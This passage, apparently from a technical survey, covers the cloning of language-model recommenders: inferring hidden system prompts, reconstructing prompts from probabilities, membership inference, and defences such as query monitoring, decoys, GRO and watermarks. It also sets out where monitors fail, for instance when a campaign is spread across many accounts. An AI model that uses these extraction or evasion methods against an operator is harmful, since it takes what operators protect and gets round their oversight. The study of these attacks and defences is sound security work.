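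The outsider then builds the clone's training data. A program makes slightly altered copies of each observed history by swapping items, deleting some or keeping only a part, and sends each copy to the original once. Suppose a viewer watched *Alien*, *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator*, and then chose *Aliens*. That history and choice form one training example. If the program deletes *Blade Runner* and the original recommends *Total Recall* for the shortened history, that pair is another. The clone trains on both the observed and the altered examples with the usual fine-tuning loss, always with the winning instruction P* in front of the history.

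The labels for the altered histories are the original recommender's answers, but the labels for the observed histories are the users' own choices. With one altered copy per history, half of the examples would teach the clone to predict users' choices rather than copy the original.

The design is also circular, because the clone scores the instructions but is trained with the one that wins. Presumably a first version of the clone, trained on the observed histories, does the scoring, and it would favour wording similar to the instruction it trained with. *P^2O* (2026) reports how strongly a 4-billion-parameter model trained to reason can depend on its training prompt. The full method trains the model with a helper prompt but takes steps to transfer what it learns to questions without the prompt. Leaving those steps out cut accuracy on questions without the prompt from 65.2% to 55.6%, below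 the 60.5% of a model trained without any helper prompt. A clone trained with P* probably needs P* in use as well.

### The experiments

The original was a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters, and the clone was a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion. Zhao and colleagues trained the original on all the interactions in each data set and gave the outsider 20% of them. They based the original on SPRec, by Gao and colleagues, but kept only its supervised fine-tuning stage to save computation.

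| Data set | Users | Items | Interactions per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoodReads (books) | 6,031 | 4,058 | 26.6 |
| Steam (games) | 29,876 | 32,094 | 6.0 |
| Amazon (beauty products) | 40,226 | 54,542 | 8.8 |

If the 20% refers to users, and each history has one altered copy, the outsider would send about 1,200 queries for books, 6,000 for games and 8,000 for beauty products. The Steam histories are so short that deleting or swapping a single game changes much of the information available to the original recommender. Altered Steam histories may therefore resemble real behaviour less than altered book histories do.

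Zhao and colleagues show the Agreement@k values in charts and describe only the trends in words. Agreement was much higher for top-50 and top-100 lists than for top-5 lists. PUDA's instructions led to higher Agreement@10 and Agreement@50 than those from two existing methods, RLPrompt and APE, on every data set.

RLPrompt uses reinforcement learning to search for a prompt, with task success as the reward. APE asks a language model to propose instructions, tests them and keeps the best. PUDA begins much as APE does, so its advantage over APE is the closest thing to a test of what crossover and mutation contribute. Zhao and colleagues suggest that APE lacks an optimisation process suited to recommendation and that RLPrompt often produces incoherent text.

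The higher agreement on long lists is hard to interpret without a baseline. Chance agreement would be only about 2.5% for top-100 lists of books, but two models trained on the same shop's data will probably include many of the same bestsellers.

Zhao and colleagues used the clone to rewrite the titles of five very unpopular items and to write fake user histories. This raised the rate at which those items appeared in users' top 50 from 0.032% to 0.093% for beauty products, from 0 to 0.066% for books, and from 0.084% to 0.164% for games.

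### What the score rewards

PUDA scores a clone on how well it predicts users' choices, not on how well it matches the original recommender. These two measures can favour different instructions, as in this invented case with four viewers.

| Viewer | Chose next | Original recommended | Clone under instruction A | Clone under instruction B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Aliens* | *Aliens* | *Aliens* | *Aliens* |
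| 2 | *Heat* | *Collateral* | *Heat* | *Collateral* |
| 3 | *Ronin* | *Ronin* | *Ronin* | *Ronin* |
| 4 | *Fargo* | *The Town* | *Casino* | *The Town* |

The clone predicts three of the four viewers correctly under instruction A and only two under B, so PUDA would keep A. But the clone matches the original on all four under B and on only two under A.

One argument for the score is that most operators also want to predict what people will choose, so an instruction that does this well is likely to have a similar effect to theirs. The argument is especially strong in PUDA's experiments because the original recommender's training labels were the users' next items, which makes predicting users and matching the recommender nearly the same task.

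The argument is weaker for a service with other aims. An operator may tell the model to favour its own productions, to avoid recommending the same director twice or to leave out films that are about to lose their licence. Each rule makes the recommendations slightly worse at predicting what viewers will watch, so PUDA would give a lower score to an instruction that included it, even though an auditor would most like to find these rules.

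The outsider could instead score instructions against the original system's answers. PUDA already collects such answers for the altered histories, so this would take no extra queries if it collected them before the search. Zhao and colleagues do not report trying this.

### Similar models, trained alike

The original and the clone had a lot in common before the first query. Both started as Llama 3.2 models that Meta had already trained to follow instructions, and both then learned to predict the next item through supervised fine-tuning. The clone's histories were also a sample of the original's training data. Any two models built this way would agree to some extent, even if neither was trained on the other's answers.

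Much of a clone's agreement with the original could come from real user histories rather than from the original's answers, since Zhu and colleagues' ID-based clones of SASRec agreed with it almost as well when trained on real histories alone as when its answers were added. For PUDA, agreement rose as the outsider's share of the data grew. That rise could come from the larger number of altered histories that the original labelled, from the observed histories themselves, or from both.

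The comparison with RLPrompt and APE does not resolve this, because every clone in it had an inferred instruction. Two more baselines would help: a clone trained on the observed histories without any queries, and a clone trained on the same data as PUDA's but with a plain instruction such as "Predict the next item". If the second did as well as PUDA, searching for an instruction would be unnecessary. This is plausible because Ye and colleagues' student models learned the effects of a fixed prompt without seeing it, and Kusano and colleagues found that simple recommendation prompts often work as well as elaborate ones.

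The hidden prompt probably also mattered less here than it would in many services. Fine-tuning on thousands of histories teaches a model to predict the next item however the instruction is worded, while a general model such as GPT-5.4, used without fine-tuning, gets all its instructions from the prompt. Cloning a recommender built on such a model, or on one from another model family, would better test how well the method handles an unknown prompt.

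### Different instructions with the same effect

Zhao and colleagues conclude that PUDA recovers "high-fidelity system instructions". Their experiments measured how closely the lists agreed and how well item promotion worked, but neither result shows whether the inferred wording resembles the operator's.

An outsider cannot distinguish two prompts if p(y | c, x) is the same for both on every question asked. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) showed that prompts with nearly the same effect can look very different. They had the open model Vicuna-7B write 100 answers to each of 100 ordinary prompts. For each prompt, they then used a program to search for a new prompt that made those answers as probable as possible. Many of the new prompts were gibberish but had nearly the same effect as the originals.

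The team measured how much two prompts differed in effect with the KL divergence, which is zero when they produce identical probabilities. For "Describe the star formation process", GPT-4 read the 100 answers and guessed "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which scored 16.3. A garbled string of word fragments scored 4.4. The program's best method came closer to the real prompt's effect than GPT-4's guess did for about 92% of the 100 prompts. The garbled prompts often worked on other models too. Gemini Pro answered 75 of them as if it had received the real prompt, but Claude 3 Haiku did so for only 36.

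Incoherent text is not enough to explain RLPrompt's lower agreement, because an incoherent prompt can reproduce behaviour better than a readable one. A readable instruction that GPT-4o wrote for PUDA may sound like something an operator would write but have a different effect from the operator's prompt.

The ambiguity is greater with a clone because training also adjusts the weights. The clone's behaviour depends on both its weights θ and its instruction P*, and the aim is to make p_θ(y | P*, x) close to the original's p(y | c, x). If P* is a poor guess, training can change θ to compensate. A good match is therefore evidence about θ and P* combined, but only weak evidence about P* alone.

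Different system prompts can produce the same recommendations, so the recommendations alone may not reveal which prompt was used. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost always leave a model in different internal states, and uses those states to reconstruct prompts exactly. Someone who sees only the recommendations can't use this method because it requires access to the internal states.

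### Prompts that contain users' histories

PUDA searches for an instruction, but a recommender's prompt may also contain example histories from other users. If the operator uses the same few examples for every request, a clone can learn their effect along with the instruction's. But many designs choose examples to suit each user. *Membership Inference Attacks on LLM-based Recommender Systems* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a "prompt composer" draws on a database of many users' histories and adapts the prompt to each user.

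The clone lacks the database that supplies the examples in the original's hidden prompt. Suppose a film service receives two similar requests and adds science-fiction examples to one prompt and crime examples to the other. With the science-fiction examples, it recommends *Aliens* 90% of the time and *Heat* 10%. With the crime examples, the figures are reversed. An outsider who cannot tell the two cases apart sees *Aliens* in half of the answers, so the best possible clone matches the original 50% of the time. A clone with access to the examples could match it 90% of the time.

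The loss is smaller if the operator chooses examples by a fixed rule from the user's own history. The examples are then a function of x, and a clone could in principle learn their effect with enough answers. But it would have to learn the database's contents indirectly, and the database grows as people watch more films. The original can recommend a new film the day after it becomes popular among viewers of *Alien*, but the clone cannot.

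He et al. investigated whether an outsider can tell if a particular user's history is in the prompt, which is a form of "membership inference". The tester already has the person's history and sees only the recommendations, without probabilities. The test's success is measured by its "advantage", 2 × (accuracy − 0.5), which is 0% for random guessing and 100% for a test that is always right.

In the first version of the study, on films and music, asking the model directly whether it had seen the user gave an advantage of over 99% with Llama 3 8B. Another test changed the user's history and checked whether the recommendations changed, on the theory that they would change less if the real history was in the prompt. Its advantage was over 70% for films and over 80% for music with Llama 2 7B. A third test measured how similar in meaning the recommended titles were to those in the user's history.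 In the later version of the study, this test performed poorly because the scores of users inside and outside the prompt overlapped almost completely.

The later version covers films, books and beauty products with Llama 4, Mistral and GPT-OSS 120B. It has two main tests. "RecInertia" also depends on how recommendations respond to a changed history, and "ItemMem" depends on how many of the person's items the model has memorised from the prompt. Both did well across models and data sets, and the newer models seemed more vulnerable than older ones. ItemMem worked about equally well with one, five or ten example histories in the prompt, while RecInertia became less effective with more examples.

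An instruction against disclosure almost eliminated the threat from asking for the prompt directly. Such instructions and output filters made the two main tests less successful in some cases, but He and colleagues found the protection unsatisfactory overall.

These tests do not reveal the missing part of the prompt to an outsider, since they only confirm a history that the tester already has. They matter for cloning mainly as evidence that the examples measurably affect the answers, an influence that a clone trained without the examples misses. If the set of examples is fixed, the clone may also pick up traces of the people in it, though nobody appears to have tested this.

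### Reconstructing prompts from probabilities

More of the prompt leaks when the outsider can see the model's probabilities. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Risks of LLM-Empowered Recommender Systems*, trained a separate model to reconstruct a recommender's prompt from its next-token probabilities. They built 1.5 million artificial training prompts in each domain from public film and book ratings, using more than ten templates for each of five recommendation tasks. The method generates several candidate prompts, runs them through the recommender and keeps the one whose probabilities are closest to those observed.

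They tested the method on TALLRec and on CoLLM, which adds vectors from a conventional recommender to the language model's input. The table shows the share of items in the user's history that the method recovered and, when the prompt included age and gender, how often it got both right.

| Original | Data | Items recovered | Age and gender both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| TALLRec | Films | 64.7% | 87.0% |
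| TALLRec | Books | 34.6% | 83.4% |
| CoLLM | Films | 51.3% | 50.1% |
| CoLLM | Books | 26.1% | 28.3% |

A version of the method trained on general instructions recovered almost none of the items, so the method's success depended mostly on learning what recommendation prompts look like. Familiar titles also helped. Of the film titles in the test, 96% also appeared in the training prompts, compared with 83% of the book titles. Book titles were nearly twice as long on average, and the method almost never recovered those longer than 20 tokens. The recommender's quality hardly mattered. When Wang and colleagues deliberately lowered TALLRec's AUC from 0.658 to 0.589, the method still recovered 62.5% of the films.

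The method recovered a smaller share of longer prompts. Going from three titles to eleven lowered all four measures by roughly 20% to 24%. A prompt with a long instruction and several other users' histories would probably be even harder to recover, but the experiments did not include one.

The threat model used by Wang and colleagues gives the outsider much more access than the one in PUDA. They assume that the outsider can send many queries and receive the model's probabilities, perhaps by intercepting them between the language model and the rest of the system. A viewer who sees three film titles has no such access. An interface that returns probabilities for only the most likely tokens, like the one Zhou and colleagues describe, gives less information than the full set.

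An outsider with that access could use reconstruction to get some of the histories that the clone is missing. Each reconstruction covers only the prompt behind one request, though, so the outsider still would not have the database from which the operator composes the next prompt.

### When the operator changes the prompt

A clone copies the original as it was when the outsider collected the answers. Suppose the film service adds "Prefer films released this year" to its system prompt in December. A clone that learned the old prompt's effects through training has no separate instruction to update, so its owner has to collect new answers and train it again.

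A clone with an inferred instruction may be easier to update, since the owner could add a similar sentence to P*, but the owner first has to work out what changed. The clone may also ignore the addition, because its training included only one instruction and so no examples of different instructions calling for different answers. *P^2O* shows that removing a familiar prompt can do harm, but it does not cover editing one. An untuned model that gets everything from its prompt should respond better to edits, but it would start as a poorer match.

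Small edits to the system prompt might matter as much as new rules. Jack and colleagues found that rewording shopping questions without changing their meaning changed the recommendations considerably. They reworded only the user's text, and rewording the system prompt could have a smaller effect, particularly in a fine-tuned recommender. If the effect is similar, an edit that the operator considers cosmetic would make a clone noticeably less faithful.

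An auditor who relies on a clone can detect changes in the original service by keeping a set of test requests with the original's answers and sending the same requests again later. If the new answers agree with the old ones clearly less than the original's answers from a single day agree with each other, the service has changed. The auditor can't tell from this drop whether the prompt, the language model, the catalogue or the search that picks the candidates changed, and a new prompt would call for different retraining than a new catalogue. If only the prompt changed, retraining the old clone should take fewer new answers than training a fresh one, but none of the studies of cloned recommenders measured how many.

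## Making cloning harder: altered outputs, limits and query monitoring

Changing the system prompt makes existing clones out of date, but an outsider can collect new answers and train again. To make cloning itself harder, an operator can show less in each answer, alter the answers, or monitor requests and respond to suspicious ones. The available defenses depend on what the operator controls, and researchers have tested most of these defenses on systems other than language-model recommenders.

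| Defence | What the owner has to control | Originals in the main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter lists | What the service displays | One ID-based recommender |
| Random replacements in the list | What the service displays | One ID-based recommender |
| Training the original to mislead clones | The model's weights | ID-based recommenders |
| Monitoring requests | The request logs | General language models |
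| Decoys | The logs and the text of the answers | A general language model |

### Shorter lists and withheld scores

The easiest defence is to recommend fewer items at a time. Zhao, Jing and colleagues found that shortening an ID-based recommender's lists made its clones match it less closely and predict people's choices less well. The maximum information in a list of 10 items is about a tenth of that in a list of 100, so an outsider needs about ten times as many lists to reach the same maximum. The team points out that customers seldom browse such long lists, but did not measure what customers lose when lists are shorter. Language-model recommenders usually show short lists anyway, so their operators have less room to shorten them.

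Scores reveal more than ranked lists do. *BAHSD*, for example, requires a score for every item, so it cannot run on a service that shows only titles. A language model's logits, the raw scores it gives every possible next token, can also expose part of its design. The model computes them by multiplying an internal vector of H numbers by a fixed matrix, so the scores for any number of prompts vary in only H independent ways. Counting those ways gives H, the model's internal width, and is a first step towards recovering its last layer.

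Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, note that the major providers have removed the interface options that made this attack possible. For models that still return scores, they propose adding noise computed from a secret key and the model's internal state, so that the same prompt always gets the same noise. Fresh noise on every request failed once an attacker averaged about 40 copies of the scores, while the keyed noise still worked beyond 50. The keyed noise hides the model's width, but it doesn't stop anyone from training a clone on the model's answers.

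Owners can also leave out explanations such as "Because you watched *Alien*". The evidence on withholding explanations comes from general-purpose language models, whose providers often hide the step-by-step reasoning behind an answer. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) tested nine ways of altering or restricting the answers of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Removing the reasoning cut a clone's mathematics score from 67.8% to 31.4% but did not affect its programming. Paraphrasing the answers barely hurt the clone, and poisoning them mainly made it less fluent in conversation.

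Hiding a model's reasoning only works if users cannot extract it. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an automated test in which extraction attacks had an average success rate of 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, which has newer safeguards. A recommender's explanation is far shorter than a chain of reasoning and often states an obvious link, so hiding it would probably protect less.

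### Replacing a tenth of the list

Zhao, Jing and colleagues also tried replacing a random 10% of each list with items from the whole catalogue. They again used one ID-based original model, NARM trained on beauty products, and built clones from three kinds of history.

| Histories used to query the original | Agreement@10, no defence | Agreement@10, 10% replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Random items | 0.626 | 0.356 |
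| Yue and colleagues' step-by-step method | 0.321 | 0.323 |
| LLM4MEA's simulated users | 0.639 | 0.448 |

The strongest clone lost almost a third of its agreement. The replaced items could account directly for only about 0.06 of that loss, so most of it must come from the clone learning worse, possibly because it treats every listed item as a real recommendation. If the histories were 50 items long, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments, the original returned 250,000 lists containing 2.5 million random items, or about 46 for each product. Many products never appear in the original's real recommendations, so the clone would learn about them only from these random items.

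The step-by-step clone did not get worse, perhaps because it already performed poorly. The random items may also have helped it by bringing products into its histories that would not otherwise have appeared there.

Zhao, Jing and colleagues call the effect on the recommender slight but give no figure. If the item a customer wants is on the list, random replacement removes it one time in ten, so a hit ratio of 50% would fall to about 45%, a large loss for a commercial recommender. An owner could leave the first few positions unchanged, since people look at those most, but a cloner also gains most from them. Customers would also notice a romantic comedy among nine science-fiction films.

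An owner who replaces some recommendations with random items should choose those items with a secret key, as Boyle and colleagues do with noise, so that repeating a request doesn't reveal which items are random.

### Training the original to mislead a clone

An owner can also train the original to return lists that are useful to people but bad for training a clone. *Defense Against Model Extraction Attacks on Recommender Systems* (WSDM 2024) does this with Gradient-based Ranking Optimization (GRO), the first defence designed for recommenders.

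The owner wants the original to have a low loss, meaning a low error in predicting what people choose, and the clone to have a high one. The owner can't see the clone, so they train a "student" model with the same design as the original to stand in for it.

A second difficulty is that training uses gradients, which measure how the loss would respond to a tiny change in a number. A ranked list can't change by a tiny amount, because items move by whole positions. GRO therefore rewrites the list as a "swap matrix" A, with a row for each position and a column for each item. If item 412 is in first place, row 1 has a 1 in column 412 and zeros elsewhere. The program can then calculate how the loss would respond if any entry rose slightly.

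Training repeats these steps:

1. The original ranks the items for a user's history, and the program writes its top k as the matrix A.
2. The student gives every item a score. Multiplying A by these scores picks out the student's scores for the listed items, in the original's order.
3. The program uses them to compute the student's loss, which is the same pairwise ranking loss that Yue and colleagues used to train clones.
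4. It computes the gradient of that loss for every entry in A. A large positive gradient means that moving the item into that position would raise the student's loss.
5. It builds a second matrix, A′, with a 1 at the largest gradient in each row.
6. It updates both models to reduce L = L_original + L_student + λ × L_swap.

For each position, the swap loss L_swap compares the item that A puts there with the item that A′ puts there, using the original's own scores:

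L_swap = average over positions of max(0, score of A's item − score of A′'s item + margin)

After training, the owner discards the student and deploys the original.

Suppose the original ranks *Aliens* first, and the student's loss falls as the student scores the first film higher. The loss would then rise most if the first film were the one the student scores lowest, perhaps *Notting Hill*, so A′ puts that film first. If the original scores *Aliens* at 3.0 and *Notting Hill* at 0.5, this position adds 2.5 plus the margin to the swap loss, and training on that loss pushes the two scores closer together. The original's own loss pushes them apart, because people who watched *Alien* rarely choose *Notting Hill* next. The weight λ sets the balance between the two losses.

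The GRO team protected BERT4Rec, an ID-based recommender, on two film data sets and on Steam games. They cloned it with Yue and colleagues' method, using 3,000 invented histories, and compared GRO with shuffling or reversing the recommendation list before showing it. On films, the original predicted people's choices better with GRO than with either alternative, and its clone was the least accurate. On Steam, GRO reduced the original's accuracy slightly more than shuffling or reversing did, but those two gave no protection, and some clones were more accurate than the original. GRO also worked when the clone was a NARM model.

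On the smaller film data set, reversing the list worked about as well as GRO against a clone trained on 1,000 histories, but failed against one trained on 5,000. A defence therefore needs testing at several query budgets.

The results measure only accuracy, so they don't show how much GRO lowers a clone's agreement with its original. The simulated clone and the real one used the same training loss, which favours the defence. The best λ ranged from 0.001 on Steam to 1.0 on the larger film data set, with no clear pattern, so an owner would have to run trial clonings to choose it.

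GRO changes the original model's weights and needs its score for every item. An operator who only prompts someone else's hosted language model can't use it, because the provider keeps the weights and the model returns text rather than scores. An operator who fine-tunes an open model has the weights, but would have to compute the probability of every candidate title at each training step, for both the original and the student. This seems feasible with 20 candidates, but no study covered here tried it.

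### Limits on requests

A cap on requests slows cloning without altering any answers, but how much it hinders an attacker depends on the method. Yue and colleagues' method collects about 250,000 lists from a beauty recommender, which would take one account more than three years at 200 requests a day. PUDA needs roughly 1,200 requests for the book data, which would take six days at the same rate.

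Query caps usually apply per account, so a cloner can get around them by opening many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns in which three AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its chatbot Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary heavy user could also reach.

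### Judging a window of traffic

A monitor can also look at what the requests contain. PRADA, an early detector for image classifiers, looks for unnatural patterns in the distances between one account's queries, but it works badly on text. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) found that it flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of cloners.

Their own detector judges a window of 1,500 queries at once, because a single question from a cloner often looks ordinary. It converts each query into a vector that represents its meaning, then compares the window with past honest traffic using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

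MMD² = (average similarity within the window) + (average similarity within honest traffic) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

If both sets of queries come from the same mixture of topics, the three average similarities are about equal and the result is close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.6 within the window, 0.4 within the honest queries and 0.35 between the two sets, the result is 0.6 + 0.4 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.3. The owner sets the alarm threshold by comparing honest windows with each other, so the method needs no examples of cloning.

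Liu, Guo and Dong tested it on 14 pairings of cloners' queries with normal queries, all of them text sent to language models.

| Cloner's share of the window | Windows flagged |
|---|---|
| 0% (false alarms) | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

The detector works much worse on smaller windows. On five of the pairings, it caught 74.4% of windows with a 5% cloner share when each window held 1,500 queries, but only 1.2% when each held 100. It also works worse when the reference traffic, which is assumed to be honest, contains cloners' queries. When these made up 1% of that traffic, detection at a 5% cloner share fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When they made up 5%, the detector flagged 62.7% of honest windows.

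Detection may also be easier in the test than in real use, because several pairings used quite different kinds of text, such as Wikipedia sentences and film reviews. Detection was weaker where the cloner's queries resembled normal ones.

### Groups of accounts

A cloning campaign spread over many accounts may not make any single account look unusual. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) describes a monitor that looks for groups of accounts whose topics shift together. Each week it summarises every account's queries, compares them with the previous month's traffic, finds the most coordinated group and scores it against those of past weeks. Khilar developed the monitor on about a million real chat messages, then tested it once on 17 later weeks.

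The monitor caught campaigns that used questions from standard data sets in 86% to 100% of those weeks, with about 2% false alarms. Monitors that judged one account at a time caught almost none in the earlier data. In that data, nearly all the accounts the monitor flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts.

The main limit is that honest users coordinate too. Students facing the same deadline ask about the same problems, and a company's scripts send the same template from several accounts. A campaign is visible only if it stands out more than the most distinctive honest group in the same week. Khilar also proves a worst-case bound. If an honest group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a fraction π of weeks, no test with a false-alarm rate of α can catch the campaign in more than α/π of weeks. If α is 1% and such a group appears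 in one week out of ten, a test can catch the campaign in at most 10% of weeks.

The monitor can flag legitimate testing. When as few as three accounts worked through a standard set of mathematics questions, as a customer comparing models might, they triggered it in about 80% of weeks. The monitor responds to a coordinated change of topic, whatever the purpose.

In the successful tests, cloners also held an unusually high share of the accounts, 14% to 50% in each window. When their share was 2.5% or below, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable. The monitor may be more useful once an investigation has found part of a campaign through payment or network records. Given 30% of the cloner's accounts, it recovered 96% to 100% of them, although this test assumed the owner knew the campaign's size.

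### When cloners are rare

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false flags if cloners are rare. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a cloner, and a detector catches 99% of cloners and wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts. Among 10,000 accounts, it flags the cloner with probability 0.99 and about 100 of the 9,999 honest ones. The chance that a flagged account belongs to a cloner is

0.99 / (0.99 + 99.99) ≈ 0.0098

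or about one in a hundred. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps much more than catching the last 1% of cloners.

| False-alarm rate | Honest accounts flagged per 10,000 | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1% |
| 0.3% | 30 | 3% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 50% |

An owner also needs a lot of data to confirm a false-alarm rate as low as 0.01%. Seeing no false alarms among 30,000 independent honest accounts would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than that. Independent samples are hard to get. Khilar had 960 honest windows without an alarm, but they came from only 24 weeks, and windows from the same week share the same news and deadlines. The data therefore showed only that the false-alarm rate was below about 12%.

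Requiring two flags would raise the share of flagged accounts that belong to cloners from 1% to about 50% if the detector's errors were independent. They often aren't, because a customer who benchmarks models every week will look like a cloner every week. The proportion of cloners matters as much as the detector. If one account in 100 belonged to a cloner, as might be true of a paid interface for developers, half the original detector's flags would be correct.

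In the first example, blocking every flagged account would shut out 100 honest customers to stop one cloner. At that rate, flags are more useful for choosing which accounts to investigate, or for triggering a response that does little harm to honest customers.

### Decoys

Dai and Dong (2026) designed such a response, called Knowledge Trap, in *Let Them Steal*. It targets cloners whose programs choose the next question from names mentioned in the last answer. The owner first prepares 1,500 decoy facts for each subject. These are true but useless for the tasks the cloner wants to copy, such as facts about obsolete medical theories, and each mentions three other decoys. The system gives each session a simple suspicion score based on the length of the questions, words such as "define" and "explain", and how long the questioning has continued. Once the score passes a threshold, the system adds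 a sentence mentioning a decoy to each answer. The cloner's program asks about that decoy, receives an answer that mentions more decoys, and uses its query budget on them.

The original was GPT-4.1, answering medical, financial and legal questions, and the clone was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With 500 queries, average agreement fell from 44.0% to 37.8%. On one set of medical questions, it fell from 62.3% to 54.1%. By comparison, adding noise to the answers lowered the average to 42.6% and reduced accuracy for honest users by 2.1%. Detecting cloners with PRADA and limiting their requests lowered the average only to 43.6%.

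The effect depends on how much cloners use the answers to choose their next questions. Agreement on medical questions fell by 7.8 points for cloners that followed the answers, by 2.6 to 4.4 points for two kinds that relied on them less, and hardly at all for those with a fixed list of questions. Cloners with a larger query budget eventually use up the decoys, and the gap on medical questions narrowed from 11.3 points at 1,000 queries to 8.1 at 2,000.

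None of 8,242 honest questions triggered the decoys, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.04%. If each question stood for one account, that would mean up to four honest accounts flagged for every cloner in the example above. The questions came from professional exams and similar tests, not from real customers' sessions. In a separate check on heavy users, the 95th-percentile score was as high as 0.57, just under the threshold of 0.6. A false flag does little harm, however, because the customer still gets the correct answer with an irrelevant sentence added.

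A recommender could plant decoy items in the same way, which might mislead the step-by-step methods for cloning ID-based recommenders because they build each history from earlier answers. But an unwanted film could displace a good one from a short list, which would harm an honest customer more than an irrelevant sentence would. The decoys would also have to reveal little about the rest of the recommender's behaviour, and no study covered here has tested how to choose them.

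### One set of defences, several cloning methods

Most defences are published with tests against one or two cloning methods. Liu, Zhao and colleagues checked whether the results hold more widely by testing ten published defences on general chatbots. The original was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the clone started as the 7-billion-parameter version, and each cloner had 1,000 queries. They used up to three cloning methods: plain fine-tuning; QEDKS, which generates follow-up questions from earlier answers; and SODA, which adds training on pairs of the original's answers and the clone's own.

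Three defences alter the original model's answers to make them worse training data for clones. ADS steers the model's word choices using gradients computed in advance. DOGe trains a replacement for the model's final layer, with a penalty for outputs that help clones learn. Trace Rewriting uses a model to rewrite each finished answer. The table shows the clones' average accuracy, in per cent, on six public tests.

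| Cloning method | No defence | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 57.6 | 56.8 | 56.6 | 57.3 |
| QEDKS | 63.3 | 59.8 | 63.8 | 62.6 |
| SODA | 57.7 | 58.3 | 57.5 | 57.1 |

The largest effect was a 3.5-point loss when ADS was used against QEDKS, while ADS and DOGe each slightly improved one clone. The benchmark may understate how much these defences can reduce fidelity, because fidelity was already low without them. On a similarity scale where unrelated texts score about 0 and identical ones score 1, the undefended plain clone scored −0.02 against the original. Plain fine-tuning had reached 0.34 in the team's separate experiments with Llama models.

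Three more defences detect cloning from the queries. Here each decision covered a batch of only 50 queries.

| Detector | Plain fine-tuning batches flagged | QEDKS batches flagged | Honest batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0 of 4 |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 1 of 4 |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0 of 4 |

MMD, which detected every window of pure cloning traffic in its designers' own tests, missed all the plain fine-tuning traffic. The smaller batch probably explains part of this, and the queries likely explain the rest, since 80% of the pool came from a public log of real chats. QEDKS generates its questions from templates and follow-ups, which gives them a recognisable pattern. With only four honest batches, the false-alarm figures are close to meaningless, because a detector that flags half of all honest batches would still raise no alarm in one test out of 16.

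The other four defences are meant to prove copying after it has happened. Three are watermarks, which did not leave a consistently detectable signal in the clones. The fourth, a test of whether one model descends from another, usually rated unrelated models as closer to the original than the real clones were.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods have cut the data that cloners harvest from Claude by around 90% to 99%. Less data doesn't necessarily mean a worse clone. In Liu, Zhao and colleagues' experiments with Llama models, plain fine-tuning reached 60.7% accuracy with 100 queries and 60.5% with 10,000. The clone's base model probably had most of that ability already. A recommender's clone has more to learn from the answers, so a cut of that size should hurt it more.

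### What remains untested for language-model recommenders

None of the studies covered here tested a defence against the cloning of a language-model recommender. The nearest test, in *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, was of defences against attempts to find out whose histories were in the prompt. Filtering the output helped most on beauty products, and in some cases worked better with larger models. The study found that a protective instruction may have to suit the attack and data set, so a general instruction such as "do not help anyone copy this service" is unlikely to do much.

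Traffic detectors would need adapting, because a viewer sends clicks instead of questions. An operator could convert the titles in each history into vectors and apply MMD to the vectors. The GRO paper suggests that unusual histories may be hard to define, since real people's behaviour is highly irregular. PUDA would be hard to detect, because it sends slightly altered copies of real histories.

An operator who builds on a hosted model also can't rely on the model provider's monitoring. All customers' requests reach the provider through the operator's account with the same system prompt, so a cloner's requests are mixed with everyone else's. Only the operator can see which customer made each request, so the operator has to do the monitoring.

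Any test of a defence would also need a clone trained without the original's answers, to show the most agreement a defence could remove. For Zhu and colleagues' ID-based film recommenders, real histories alone gave almost the full agreement, so even a perfect defence of the answers would have reduced it very little.

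## Proving that a recommender is a clone

An operator who finds a rival making similar recommendations may suspect that the rival trained a clone on the operator's recommendations. Similar lists are weak evidence of this, because good recommenders agree anyway, partly by chance and partly because they have learned the same things about people's tastes.

The owner needs a signal that an independent recommender would not show. The usual approach is a watermark, a hidden pattern that the owner adds to the original's answers so that a clone will learn it along with the recommendations. The owner then queries the suspect and tests for the pattern. The null hypothesis is that the suspect is independent, and the p-value is the probability that an independent recommender would show a pattern at least as strong.

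### Memorised sequences

Zhang, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Recommender Systems*, built the first watermark for recommenders, called AOW. The original memorises a sequence of items that almost no customer would choose:

1. The owner trains a recommender on ordinary data and picks a starting item, such as *Alien*.
2. The recommender scores every item as a continuation. The owner picks one at random from the 100 lowest, perhaps *Notting Hill*.
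3. The owner adds it to the sequence and repeats step 2 until the sequence has between 2 and 20 items.
4. The owner adds copies of the sequence to the training data, one for every ten real users, and trains the recommender again.

To test a suspected clone, the owner enters the first item of the sequence, then the first two, and so on, and checks each time whether the next item is near the top of the list. With five-item sequences, the marked BERT4Rec model ranked the right item first every time on all four data sets. The mark lowered its HR@10 by at most 0.6 points.

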